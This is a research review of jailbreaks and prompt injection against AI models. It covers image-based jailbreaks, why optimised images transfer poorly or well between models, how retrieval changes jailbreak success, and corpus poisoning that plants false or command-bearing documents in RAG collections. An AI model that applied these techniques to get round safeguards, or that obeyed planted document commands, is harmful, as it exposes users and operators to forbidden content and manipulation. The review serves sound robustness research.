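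This kind of misunderstanding hides a weakness to image requests, while CogVLM's confusion about text made one look worse than it was. *MMAligner* checked for both problems. Two models judged that at least 97% of the harmful pairs had the same intent in both forms. When the four open models failed to refuse an image request, they addressed it at least partly in 83% to 98% of cases.

The choice of judge can change the rates as much as the channel does. In *MUSE*, GPT-4o classed 12.1% of 190 responses from longer attacks as full compliance, while GPT-5.2 classed only 4.7% of the same responses that way. Using one judge throughout helps, but its errors may still depend on the channel. In *VoxSafeBench*, jailbroken models wrote longer and more detailed unsafe answers to text than to speech. A judge that looks for usable detail could therefore rate the text answers as worse.

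Many comparisons also set a carefully designed image or recording against a plain typed question, although an attacker can refine the typed version too. In *MUSE*, direct typed requests got full answers 3.1% of the time on average, but a method that kept rewriting them got full answers 46% to 93% of the time, depending on the model.

When the text is already a jailbreak, changing the channel gives mixed results. *Now You Hear Me* (2026) compares a known text jailbreak with an enhanced audio version. On one set of requests, the audio version raised the success rate from 44.4% to 57.9% against GPT-4o Realtime but lowered it from 98.9% to 84.6% against Qwen2.5-Omni. A comparison can also favour text if it reuses attacks made for text. Balakrishnan and colleagues converted 1,000 existing text attacks into images, including many that software had optimised as text. Such attacks may lose their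 effect as images even if the model is no better at refusing harmful requests in that form.

### Refusal training tied to words

The usual explanation for image jailbreaks is that companies mainly use written examples to train models to refuse. *MM-SafetyBench* suggests that a relevant picture activates a part of the model that learned to connect images with language without safety training. The model may then fail to detect that a request is harmful, even though it has learned to refuse such requests.

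The *MMAligner* researchers tested this inside four open models. They used text to find the direction in a model's internal states that separates harmful requests it refuses from safe ones. A request's position along that direction is

s(x) = (e(x) − μ) · d,

where e(x) is the model's internal state for request x, μ is the average state for safe requests and d is the direction, with length one. They then pushed the states for harmless image requests along d until the models began to refuse. The median push needed, τ, marks the boundary.

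A push of that size made the models refuse 68% to 92% of harmless image requests, while equal pushes in the opposite direction or at right angles made them refuse at most 18%. So the ability to refuse, learned from text, still works with images. But harmful image requests often fall short of the boundary. In Qwen2.5-VL, 91.6% of harmful text requests were past it, compared with 42.6% of the image versions. Training that moved harmful image requests past the boundary raised the average refusal rate to 99% and reduced general usefulness by less than 2%.

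Li and colleagues found a related difference at the level of single neurons. Across ten models, they identified an average of 88 neurons per model that drive refusals of harmful text. Disabling these cut refusals by 9 to 33 points. They found at most nine such neurons for harmful pictures, and disabling those had no consistent effect.

Speech can also reveal a danger that the words alone don't. In *VoxSafeBench*, a child asks how to use a power drill, and only the voice reveals the speaker's age. Gemini-3-Pro took the speaker's age into account in 39.5% of such cases. When the researchers stated in writing that the speaker was a child, the safest text model did so in 92.5% of cases.

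These results fit the idea that refusal depends heavily on words and that training only partly covers other signals. They don't prove that the training data caused the gap, because none of these experiments compared models that differed only in their mix of text and image training data.

### Why images hinder injections and help jailbreaks

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the Pictionary defence, point out that refusing harmful content and following instructions are distinct behaviours, and that a model can do both less reliably when the input is an image. This makes a command planted by an attacker less likely to work, but makes it easier for a user to get forbidden content.

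Let f be the probability that a model tries to do what a piece of content asks, and r the probability that it then refuses because the content is harmful. An ordinary planted command succeeds with probability f, and a forbidden request succeeds with probability f(1 − r). Suppose, for illustration, that f is 90% and r is 95% for text. For images, suppose that r is 40%, and that f is 90% if the user's typed message tells the model to work from the image and 20% otherwise.

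| Attack | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary command planted by a third party | 90% | 20% |
| Forbidden request from the user | 4.5% | 54% |
| Forbidden request planted by a third party | 4.5% | 12% |

The typed message matters because it gives the image the user's authority, which an image from an outsider lacks. FigStep's image succeeded against LLaVA in 4% of cases when sent alone and in 92% when sent with the typed message.

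The fixed injections in DirectInject stopped working on GPT-5.4 mini when the documents were presented as images, but in *MMAligner*, adding images to harmful requests cut the same model's refusals by 26 points.

A company that adopts Pictionary should therefore test jailbreaks as well as injections. A user could put a harmful request in an attachment, which the company's own software would then turn into an image. The added risk should be small if the model refuses harmful requests equally well as text and as images of text. The software could also screen the original text for harmful requests before drawing it.

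## Optimised image jailbreaks that do not carry over between models

A FigStep image works because the model can read the words in it. An attacker with a copy of a model can instead use a computer to adjust an image's pixels until the model answers harmful requests. The result may look like noise or an ordinary photograph. Transfer here means that an attack made on one model also works on another, and it seems to depend on the channel. Text jailbreaks optimised on open models have often worked on other models, while optimised images at first almost never did.

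Transfer matters because an attacker needs a model's internal numbers, or weights, to work out how to change the pixels, and the makers of commercial models keep these secret. The attacker therefore has to make the image on an open model, called the surrogate, and hope that it works on the commercial one. This approach had already worked with text in 2023, when an attack called GCG used open models to find strings of characters that also jailbroke GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's Bard.

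### Forty models and almost no transfer

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tried to find image jailbreaks that carry over between models, using more than 40 open models. Most of these join an image encoder to a language model through a connector, a small network that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use.

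To make an image, the researchers took pairs of harmful requests and compliant answers and adjusted the pixels to minimise

L(image) = −log ∏<sub>n</sub> ∏<sub>m</sub> p<sub>m</sub>(answer<sub>n</sub> | request<sub>n</sub>, image),

where n runs over the pairs, m runs over the attacked models and p<sub>m</sub> is the probability that model m gives the answer. One image had to work for every request, which makes it a universal jailbreak.

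The researchers optimised images against 30 models, one model at a time. They jailbroke every model in fewer than 500 steps, whether or not its language model had received safety training. None of the images worked on any other model, even one with the same image encoder or the same language model. The researchers then optimised images against three groups of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group, even on requests not used in the optimisation, but it did not jailbreak any model outside the group.

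The images carried over only to near copies of the attacked model. The researchers trained four models from the same starting point on overlapping data and had Claude 3 Opus score how harmful and helpful their answers were. An image optimised against one of the four raised the others' scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. Further training weakened the effect. After a model had gone through its training data twice more, an image optimised against the earlier version raised its score only from about 30% to about 40%.

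Images optimised on eight close relatives of a target did much better, bringing most targets' scores close to the maximum. In the one target that resisted, the researchers had trained the connector by itself before training it together with the language model. This difference in training is small, which suggests that the connector matters a lot to whether an image transfers.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that image jailbreaks may also fail to transfer because an image gives the attacker too many options. A GCG string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 has about 10<sup>104</sup> possible values, while a 512 by 512 pixel image has about 10<sup>1,900,000</sup>. With that many options, the search can find an image that exploits peculiarities of one model, or of eight at once, rather than a weakness that models share. That would explain why breaking eight models took about as many steps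 as breaking one.

### Shared inputs and private representations

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer a broader explanation. Text is data that all models share, they argue, while an image acts more like a disturbance of one model's internal representation. They illustrate this with a network that turns an input x into a list of H numbers, φ(x), and takes a weighted sum of them:

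f(x) = w · φ(x).

Here φ(x) is the representation and w is the list of weights. A second network gives the same outputs but stores its information differently. For some invertible matrix Q, its representation is Q<sup>−1</sup>φ(x) and its weights are Q<sup>T</sup>w. The two changes cancel out:

f̃(x) = (Q<sup>T</sup>w) · (Q<sup>−1</sup>φ(x)) = w · φ(x) = f(x).

Suppose an attacker changes the input from x to x + δ. The two networks give the same output for every input, so f̃(x + δ) = f(x + δ) and the attack transfers perfectly.

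Now suppose the attacker leaves the input alone and adds a disturbance d to the representation. The first network's output changes by w · d. The second network's output changes by

(Q<sup>T</sup>w) · d = w · (Qd).

The effect is the same only if w · (Qd) = w · d, so the two representations must be aligned in the direction that matters for the attack. Suppose each representation has two numbers and Q is a quarter turn. If the first network's output depends only on the first number, so that w = (1, 0), then the second network's output depends only on the second number. Increasing the first number therefore changes the first network's output but not the second network's.

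Gupta and colleagues then let Q be a random rotation or reflection. The most effective disturbance of a given size points along w, and the share of its effect that carries over to the second network is

R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖².

This is the cosine of the angle between w and a random direction, so it behaves like one coordinate of a random unit vector. The squares of all H coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/H, and the average size of R is about √(2/(πH)). Several of the language models that Gupta and colleagues tested use 4,096-dimensional representations, which gives an average of √(2/(π × 4,096)) ≈ 0.012. The transferred effect is therefore about 1.2% as large as the original on average, and half the time it pushes the output the wrong way.

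The average size of R falls in proportion to 1/√H, so halving it takes four times as many dimensions. Large transfers become rare much faster, since the probability that |R| is at least t is no more than 2·exp(−(H − 1)t²/2). For H = 4,096, the chance that at least a tenth of the effect carries over is below three in a billion.

### Tests on classifiers, soft prompts and text

Gupta and colleagues first tested the idea on ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. Pixel changes that made one classifier mistake one kind of object for another worked almost as well on the others. Changes to a classifier's internal representations also fooled that classifier, but rarely the others. Changes at the first layer sometimes transferred, perhaps because the classifiers' representations had not yet diverged much.

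For language models, the researchers used soft prompts, which are lists of numbers fed directly into a model in place of words. Soft prompts optimised to jailbreak one of eight models mostly failed on others with representations of the same size. They did transfer among 13 versions of a single Llama 3 model that the researchers had further trained on different data. The representations of those versions were closely aligned, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. However, repeating the optimisation often gave quite different results, so the failures on other models are weaker evidence that these jailbreaks do not transfer.

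The third test is the closest match to the 2024 failures because it used 16 models from the suite that Schaeffer and colleagues had mainly attacked. The attack was a string of text, optimised on two models and tried on the other 14 with no image present. Its success rate on those 14 ranged from 0% to 100%. It tended to be higher when the models were built on related language models, while sharing an image encoder made little difference. Related language models can't fully explain why text transferred better than images, because the images had failed to transfer even between models with the same language model.

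The researchers also skipped the image encoder and connector and optimised the numbers that the connector would have passed to the language model. These attacks did transfer, which again suggests that the connector is the obstacle. Ordinary users can't attack a product this way because they can upload only images.

### Where the analogy is loose

An image is shared data too, since every model receives the same pixels. The derivation assumes that two vision-language models give the same output for every input. If they did, an optimised image would transfer perfectly between them. The failures therefore show that the models respond differently to these unusual images, contrary to that assumption. The derivation can explain why a disturbance inside a model fails to transfer, but not why an image should count as such a disturbance. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by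 more than a rotation. They also tested only models with separate connectors, although most leading models learn to process images and text together.

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports that text jailbreaks are more likely to carry over between models with similar representations, so the fact that two models both accept text is not enough to ensure transfer. It also warns that evaluations with weak judges tend to overestimate transfer significantly.

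Some optimised images transfer very well between models. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, made small changes to images so that models would describe them as a different target image, such as a market scene. They optimised the changes on three open image encoders, without access to the models they attacked. The attack succeeded in 77.1% of cases on average across ten leading commercial models, including 77.2% on GPT-5.4 and 81.6% on Claude 4.6. An attack counted as successful if the model's description of the altered image was close enough to its description of the target image.

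The same method hid unsafe images from models acting as moderators. GPT-5.5's detection rate fell from 76.3% to 9.1%, and Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. The attack changes what the model detects in the image, not which requests it refuses, so it isn't a jailbreak. But it shows that an image attack can transfer between models when it relies on something they have in common. Models that describe pictures correctly must identify roughly the same scenes as markets, but the noise patterns that lead to a compliant answer can differ from model to model.

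### Overfitting to the attacked model

An attack overfits when it relies on peculiarities of the model it was made on. *FORCE* (Lin, Paren and colleagues, 2025) studied how this happens in LLaVA-1.5, an open model. Tiny changes to the model's weights could make a successful image fail, so the image was unlikely to work on a different model. Mixing in features from an ordinary image also broke the attack much sooner in the early layers than in the late ones. As the optimisation went on, the attack depended more on fine pixel detail and less on the broad shapes that carry most of a picture's meaning.

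Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, tested an earlier attack that optimises an image and a string of text together. It succeeded on 97.8% of requests to the model it was optimised on, but on an average of only 20.0% across five other models. Those five models answered 40.6% of the requests without any attack, so the optimised input had made them less likely to comply.

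In *Mosaic*, Lan, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that optimised images worked better when the surrogate model came from the same family as the target. They call this "surrogate dependency". It is a serious problem for anyone attacking a commercial model, because there is usually no open model from the same family.

### Later attacks that transferred

Researchers have since made images that transfer better, mainly by preventing the search from relying on such peculiarities. Lin and colleagues limited the attack's dependence on early layers and fine detail. Cui and colleagues required an image to keep working when it was moved, rotated or resized, penalised pixel noise, and rewarded answers with the right meaning instead of exact wording.

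These constraints lowered the success rate on the attacked model but raised it on others. In Cui and colleagues' test with the SafeBench requests, an image made without the constraints succeeded 89.8% of the time on the attacked model and 52.0% on four others. With the constraints, the rates were 81.6% and 71.8%. Shapes resembling letters appeared in the constrained images. Cui and colleagues suggest that models respond to these shapes in similar ways because so many models have learned to read text in pictures. If so, the images transferred partly because they had become more like the readable text that FigStep uses.

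The table compares four later methods. The success rates are for models other than the surrogates.

| Study | Open models | Commercial models | What the attacker used besides one fixed image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 2% to 92% | 1% to 19% | Up to 100 images per request |
| Cui and colleagues | 52% to 71%, averaged over five models | 32%, averaged over three models | Reworded requests |
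| Lan and colleagues | Lower across families than within one | 67% to 71% | Altered text, feedback from the target and up to ten rounds |
| Zhang, Hu and colleagues | 70% and 79% | 42% and 47% | Small classifiers trained on the target's responses |

Lin and colleagues' high success rates come from older open models with separate connectors. On two newer open models that process images and text together, the rates were between 2% and 28%. The relative gains on commercial models sound large because the starting rates were low. On one set of 100 requests, the new method doubled the success rate against GPT-5, from one request to two. With a single image per request, it succeeded on 2% of those requests against GPT-5, 3% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none against Claude Sonnet 4.

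Cui and colleagues provide the best evidence that one fixed image can work across requests and models. They made the image using only Qwen2-VL-7B and paired it with a reworded version of each request. On AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests, five other open models answered 6.0% of requests without the attack and 52.2% with it. For most of the models, the rewording explains little of this increase. Qwen2.5-VL, for example, answered 0.4% of the reworded requests without the image and 35.8% with it. LLaVA-1.6, however, already answered 91.2% without the image, so its 92.9% with the image is almost no evidence about transfer.

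The effect on commercial models was smaller. Three small models, GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, answered an average of 32.3% of a milder set of requests under attack, compared with 20.0% without an attack.

Lan and colleagues report much higher rates, at 69.7% for GPT-4o, 70.7% for Gemini 3.0 Flash and 67.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but much of this success does not depend on the optimised image, since the rest of the method succeeded 40% to 45% of the time without it. The attacker also revised the text and image after seeing the target's answers, so the attack was adapted to the target and is not transfer in the strict sense.

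The most recent study, *Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), starts from two images that jailbreak a model and looks for a curve between them along which every image works. On Qwen3-VL-8B, all 21 images sampled along such a curve succeeded, compared with 12 of 21 along a straight line. Successful images can therefore form a connected region, which an attacker could search for images that also work on other models.

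To guide that search, Zhang, Hu and colleagues trained two small classifiers for each target model on its observed responses. One predicts whether the target will answer, and the other whether its answer will be harmful. The resulting images succeeded 41.9% of the time on GPT-5.6 and 47.1% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 17.3% and 19.7% for FigStep. When they removed one classifier, success on the open model InternVL3.5-8B fell from 70.0% to 54.9% or 39.3%, depending on which one they removed.

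The averages also combine very different requests. GPT-5.6 gave a prohibited answer to 59.8% of the requests for financial advice but only 20.6% of those about illegal activity. Cui and colleagues left financial, legal and health advice out of their SafeBench test because models may differ on whether such answers are harmful.

The same team also tested a single image for all requests. It succeeded on 34 of 40 new requests to Qwen3-VL-8B and on 22 of 40 to InternVL3.5-8B. They don't report a result for this image on the commercial models.

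Cui and colleagues also ran Lin and colleagues' method with Qwen3-VL-8B as the surrogate, and it succeeded 66.1% of the time on InternVL3.5-8B and 74.6% on Gemma-3-12B. Lin and colleagues had used an older surrogate, LLaVA-1.5, and found rates of only 2% to 28% on newer open models. The two tests also used different targets, requests and judges, so the surrogate may not be the main reason for the gap. But Cui and colleagues also found that a larger surrogate generally produced images that transferred better, so a low transfer rate may partly reflect a poor choice of surrogate.

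### What the early failure showed about robustness

The 2024 experiments showed that images optimised in one particular way rarely worked on models they had not been optimised against. That gave some protection to companies that keep their weights secret, because an attacker could not rely on an image made using an open model. It did not protect the open models, since the researchers had the weights and broke every model they attacked that way. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that their results suggest vision-language models "may be more robust" to transferred attacks. They stressed that they were not ruling out such attacks, and that a different optimisation method might have changed the findings significantly.

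A company that builds its office assistant by lightly retraining an open model has less protection against image jailbreaks that transfer than one that trains its own model. An attacker can download the original and make several slightly different versions of it, much like the closely related models that produced strong transfer in 2024. Keeping the retrained weights secret would help little unless the retraining changed how the model handles images.

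None of the four later studies shows that one fixed image, made without information from the target, reliably gets leading commercial models to comply with many kinds of harmful request. The methods with the highest success rates on commercial models all use information from the target's answers. A test that only replays images made on other models would miss these methods, so a model could pass it and still be easy to jailbreak through images.

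## Chat jailbreaks and planted documents in retrieval systems

A jailbreak can stop working when the software around the model changes, even if the model stays the same. Adding document retrieval (RAG) to a chat assistant is one such change. A user can still type a jailbreak, and an outsider can now plant a document for the system to fetch.

### From the shared drive to the answer

Suppose the employee asks the office assistant what penalty the contract sets for late delivery. The software has already chunked the files on the shared drive, which means it has cut each one into short passages. Whole files would take up too much of the model's context, and a search over passages can find the right clause.

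In the first retrieval, the software scores every chunk against the question and keeps the best ones. A keyword method such as BM25 scores a chunk by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. A dense retriever uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score is usually the cosine of the angle between the question's list and the chunk's list. Hybrid search combines both methods.

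A reranker then processes each of those chunks together with the question. This is too slow to do for a whole drive, but it is a better test of whether a chunk answers the question. The model then generates an answer from the few top-ranked chunks.

With retrieval, the answer is

r = G(i ⊕ D<sub>k</sub>(q) ⊕ q),

where G is the model, i the developer's instruction, q the user's message, D<sub>k</sub>(q) the k passages that the search returns for it, and ⊕ joins texts together. Without retrieval, the answer is G(i′ ⊕ q), with a different instruction i′. The passages depend on q, so any words an attacker adds to the question can also change what the system fetches.

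### Jailbreak suffixes that fail once documents arrive

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, tested whether jailbreaks made for plain chat still work on the same model with retrieval. They used GCG, which searches for a gibberish suffix to add to a harmful question, and AutoDAN, which searches for a readable one. The attacker had the model's weights and could run the search engine, but could not change the documents. For each of two models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B v0.3, the researchers picked 50 questions that the model refused both with and without documents, and ran each method five times per question.

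Suffixes optimised without documents often jailbroke Llama-3-8B in plain chat. Most failed once the system added documents, regardless of how many. AutoDAN's suffixes carried over slightly better than GCG's, and the drop in success was smaller on Mistral. The search had tuned each suffix to one exact prompt, and retrieval changes that prompt. Retrieval also changes the developer's instruction, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the failure comes from the documents.

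The researchers then optimised suffixes alongside the five passages that the system had fetched for the original question. These suffixes worked well as long as the passages stayed fixed. In real use, however, the system searches with the whole message, including the suffix, so it fetches different passages. The success rate then dropped, although it stayed above that of suffixes optimised without documents.

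An and colleagues used only BM25, whose results depend directly on the words added, so the drop might be smaller with a dense retriever. They also suggest workarounds, such as tuning a suffix against many sets of documents at once. The failures therefore show that two existing methods work poorly against RAG, but they are little evidence that giving a model documents makes it harder to jailbreak.

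### Plain questions that start to work

Without a suffix, documents had the opposite effect. An and colleagues put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models from 2024 or earlier, with and without the five best-matching paragraphs from English Wikipedia. The classifier Llama Guard 2 judged the answers. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without documents and 9.2% with them. The share of unsafe answers changed markedly for eight of the 11 models, and for most of those eight it rose.

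The researchers also judged whether the retrieved paragraphs themselves contained a harmful answer. The table gives the share of unsafe answers in each case.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 7.8% | 26.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5% | 2.7% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
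| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 3.5% | 11.7% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 8.7% | 19.9% | 60.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Zephyr | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

Only 5.3% of the questions fetched an unsafe paragraph. Llama-3-8B's overall rate is therefore 0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5%, or 9.2%, and questions that fetched safe documents account for about four fifths of it. The last column probably overstates the effect of unsafe documents, because most of them concerned malware and models may answer questions about malware more readily anyway.

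An and colleagues read a sample of these answers and found that models sometimes put harmless information to harmful use. One model used a passage about police tracking cars by GPS to give advice on evading pursuit. Models also added harmful details from their own knowledge, even when told to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training covers questions asked on their own but not the task of summarising sources, though they did not test this by retraining a model.

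The models' safety rankings mostly held when documents were added. Nine of the 55 pairs of models (16%) swapped places in the published orders, compared with 45% when Sakib and colleagues moved an injected command between a tool's output and its description. Four of the nine swaps involve Gemma-7B, which seems safe with documents because it uses them badly. It refused 22.2% of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents, while no other model refused more than 4.7%. In each of the other five swaps, the two models' rates without documents were within 1.5 points of each other.

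So changing a system does not always invert rankings. But the harmful request stayed in the user's message throughout, whereas Sakib and colleagues moved the attack to another channel. The 11 models also ranged from almost never answering the questions to answering more than a third of them, and such wide gaps make their order hard to change.

### Two later tests

In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) let five small models, including GPT-4o-mini, search Wikipedia or the open web. On one set of harmful requests, the average refusal rate fell from 97% without search to 80% with Wikipedia. On another, it fell from 84% to 63%. Every model refused less often on both sets. This supports An and colleagues' main finding, although the models also ran inside agent software with its own prompts and tools, which may have lowered refusals too.

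Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, separated the possible causes. They wrote harmful questions whose answers are in Wikipedia and put 346 of them to five open models under four conditions: no documents, documents that included the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless documents. The researchers chose the documents themselves, so a poor search engine could not make a model look safe. The table shows the share of harmful questions the models answered correctly.

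| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same topic | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Because a correct answer is not always harmful, three safety classifiers judged the answers separately, and the majority decided. By this measure too, every model was least safe when the documents contained the answer. When the documents were only on the same topic, Gemma, Llama and Ministral were about as safe as they were without documents, or safer. Phi was slightly less safe, and Qwen was clearly less safe.

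This only partly replicates An and colleagues' finding that safe documents made most models less safe. The type of question may explain the difference. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out requests to write harmful content, while An and colleagues' examples include a request for a misleading speech on climate change, which a model can write from almost any text on the subject. The results for random documents also count against Yu and colleagues' view that the drop in safety depends little on what the system retrieves.

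The order of the models was less stable this time. Phi was safest and Llama second, both without documents and with the answer included, but Qwen fell from third to last. An and colleagues had concluded that the safest model without retrieval will probably be the safest with it. That still held, but a company choosing between Qwen and Gemma from chat tests alone would have picked the less safe one for RAG.

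Some of the apparent safety came from irrelevant documents rather than caution. When asked about a method of causing fatal car crashes, Phi refused on ethical grounds if it had no documents. When it was given random documents about gardening, it replied that they contained nothing on the subject. Both replies count as refusals, but Phi might have answered in the second case if the search had found a relevant document.

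### Planted documents in a longer pipeline

In corpus poisoning, an attacker plants documents in the collection that a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system searches. A planted document may contain a command, which makes it an indirect prompt injection, or only a false statement. For example, a supplier with access to a customer's shared drive could add a file that falsely says their contract sets no penalty for late delivery. A model that ignores commands in documents might still repeat the false statement, because it is meant to draw facts from documents.

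Many tests of such attacks skip chunking and reranking. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) compared three existing attacks and their own new one in a simple pipeline and a full one. These are the success rates for questions from Natural Questions, a standard set of real search queries, with GPT-4o writing the answers.

| Attack | First retrieval only | With chunking and reranking |
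|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 88.20% | 13.25% |
| The RAG Paradox | 90.17% | 15.13% |
| Joint-GCG | 94.33% | 32.16% |
| New attack | 92.81% | 92.19% |

In the simple pipeline, the four attacks look about equally dangerous. The full pipeline stops most of the older ones but barely affects the new one, which the researchers optimised for the whole pipeline. They wrote documents so that wherever the software splits them, each part makes sense alone and matches the question. They tuned the wording with an open reranker similar to the target's. The gap between 13.25% and 92.19% therefore largely reflects the difference between an attack transferred from a simpler system and one adapted to the system under test.

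### Signal retention

Nie and colleagues explain the failures by what chunking does to a document's match with the question. They define the signal retention rate as

SRR = max<sub>c</sub> s(q, c) / s(q, D),

where s(q, D) is the similarity between question q and the whole planted document D, and the maximum is over the chunks c that the software cuts from it. Suppose a planted file about the contract has a similarity of 0.80 with the employee's question. As a whole, it outranks an honest passage with a similarity of 0.60. Cut into four chunks, it yields similarities of 0.26, 0.22, 0.18 and 0.10. The retention rate is 0.26 / 0.80, or about 0.33, and even the best chunk now loses to the honest passage.

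With 128-character chunks (about 20 words), median retention was 0.32 for PoisonedRAG, 0.34 for The RAG Paradox and 0.30 for Joint-GCG, compared with 0.81 for the new attack. Nie and colleagues found that rerankers reliably promote chunks only when retention is above about 0.70. No document from the older attacks reached that level at this chunk size.

That account does not fit all of their results. The new attack's 92.19% success rate falls within the range they report for 512-character chunks (89% to 94%) and above the range for 128-character chunks (80% to 85%), so the main comparison probably used the longer chunks. At that length, PoisonedRAG's median retention was about 0.71, so roughly half its documents should have passed the threshold, yet only 13% of the attacks succeeded. Either the reranker removed many documents for other reasons or the threshold is wrong. The retention measure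 uses only similarity scores from the first retrieval, so it does not capture the reranker's effect.

PoisonedRAG's low retention at 128 characters is also odd, because the method puts the expected question at the start of a false passage. Questions in this set average about nine words, so the first chunk should contain the whole question and match the user's query almost perfectly. Chunking could still defeat the attack by separating the question from the false answer, but retention would then be high.

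The paper is also inconsistent about which part of the optimisation matters most. Its text describes the reranker as the most important target, but in its table, removing the reranker objective cuts the success rate to 55.8%, while removing the objective that keeps each chunk coherent cuts it to 43.4%. The finding that attacks built for a simple pipeline can fail in a longer one is plausible and agrees with other work, but the exact size of the drop needs independent replication.

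### Getting past the first retrieval

In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied whether planted commands get retrieved at all. They used 11 public document collections with 100 questions each and planted one malicious document per question. A document containing only the attacker's command never appeared among the top five results. Tests that place a command directly in the model's context don't measure whether it would be retrieved.

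This obstacle is weak against an adapted attack, however. The researchers used an automated search to find a short string, usually five to ten tokens long, that makes a document match a chosen question. The attacker needs only ordinary paid access to the embedding model and does not need to see the other documents. In most collections, the planted document almost always reached the top five once the string was added. In the two hardest collections, a string of about 15 tokens typically got it there more than 80% of the time. All eight embedding models tested were vulnerable.

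The attack's success depended more on how closely the honest documents matched the question than on the size of the collection. In a medical collection where every attack succeeded, the fifth-best match among the honest documents had an average similarity of about 0.64 to the question. In MS MARCO, a collection of web passages, the average was 0.75 for questions where the attack succeeded and 0.82 where it failed. A planted file about late delivery is therefore less likely to succeed on a drive full of contracts than on one where a single file mentions the subject.

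Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, found that an attacker who knows the question may not need optimisation to get planted documents retrieved. For each question, they planted five documents that repeated the question and then added an injected command. At least one of the five reached the top ten results for 82% to 100% of questions, depending on the collection and search method. With hybrid search, a single planted document reached the top ten for 100% of questions in one collection and 89% in the other. For long questions, documents containing only two randomly chosen words from the question reached the top ten 39.5% of the time, and those containing four did so 89.5% of the time.

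Simple repetition did worse in some of Chang and colleagues' tests. In a collection of arguments, where the questions average 193 words, the planted document reached the top five results only about 20% of the time. The test was harder because they planted one document instead of five and counted five results instead of ten. Sung and colleagues used small collections, of about 5,200 and 3,600 documents, and measured only what the search returned, not what a model did with it.

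The studies seem to disagree more sharply about hybrid search. Thornton (2026) reports in *Semantic Chameleon* that hybrid search cut the success rate of one optimised attack from 38% to 0%, and recommends it as a first defence. The test used only 50 attacks, so the true success rate could plausibly be as high as about 6%. The attack also needed the search to return two planted documents together, and its text was optimised for a dense retriever. Such text may share few words with the question and so score badly on keywords. Hybrid search does little against a document that repeats the question, because that document scores well on both keywords and dense retrieval.

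### Transfer between retrievers

An attacker may not know which embedding model a company uses. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) optimised planted documents against each of eight dense retrievers and then tried them on the other seven. They counted an attack as successful if a planted document reached the top 20. With 50 planted documents and full access to the retriever, the success rate ranged from 0% on GTE to 99.5% on Contriever, an older model. When they reused the documents on a different retriever, the rate was below 1% for every pair.

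Chang and colleagues found much more transfer. Strings optimised on OpenAI's embedding model worked 74% of the time on average across the models they tested, and strings made on one Qwen model generally worked on others from the same family. But some strings transferred poorly. Those made on the smallest Qwen model succeeded only 10% of the time on OpenAI's model.

Li and colleagues' documents consisted of mixed-language fragments and had to match questions that the attacker had never seen, in collections of millions of documents. Chang and colleagues instead wrote each string for one known question, and tested transfer in a collection of 58,000 financial documents. Their strings often contained ordinary words such as "business", which different embedding models may represent in similar ways. As with the optimised images, an attack seems to transfer better when it relies on something the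 models share.

The near-zero rates are therefore good evidence that reused gibberish rarely works on another retriever. They provide little evidence about attackers who can guess the question or copy the retriever's behaviour, and Li and colleagues name attacks through such a copy as an open threat. These studies also don't establish how much a reranker helps. Chang and colleagues left rerankers out, and Sung and colleagues tested only one that removes near-duplicates, which made no difference to how often planted documents got in. A reranker that scores passages by how well they answer the question may even favour a false passage that answers it directly.

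### Success rates for each stage

A single end-to-end success rate does not show which part of the pipeline stopped an attack. A planted document reaches the model only if the search retrieves it and the reranker keeps it, and the attack may still fail once the model processes the document.

Suppose two office assistants each have an attack success rate of 10%. The first retrieves the planted file in 10% of cases, and the attack works whenever it does. The second always retrieves the file, but the attack works in only 10% of cases. If the attacker learns to write files that match the question, the first assistant's rate can rise to 100%, while the second's stays at 10%.

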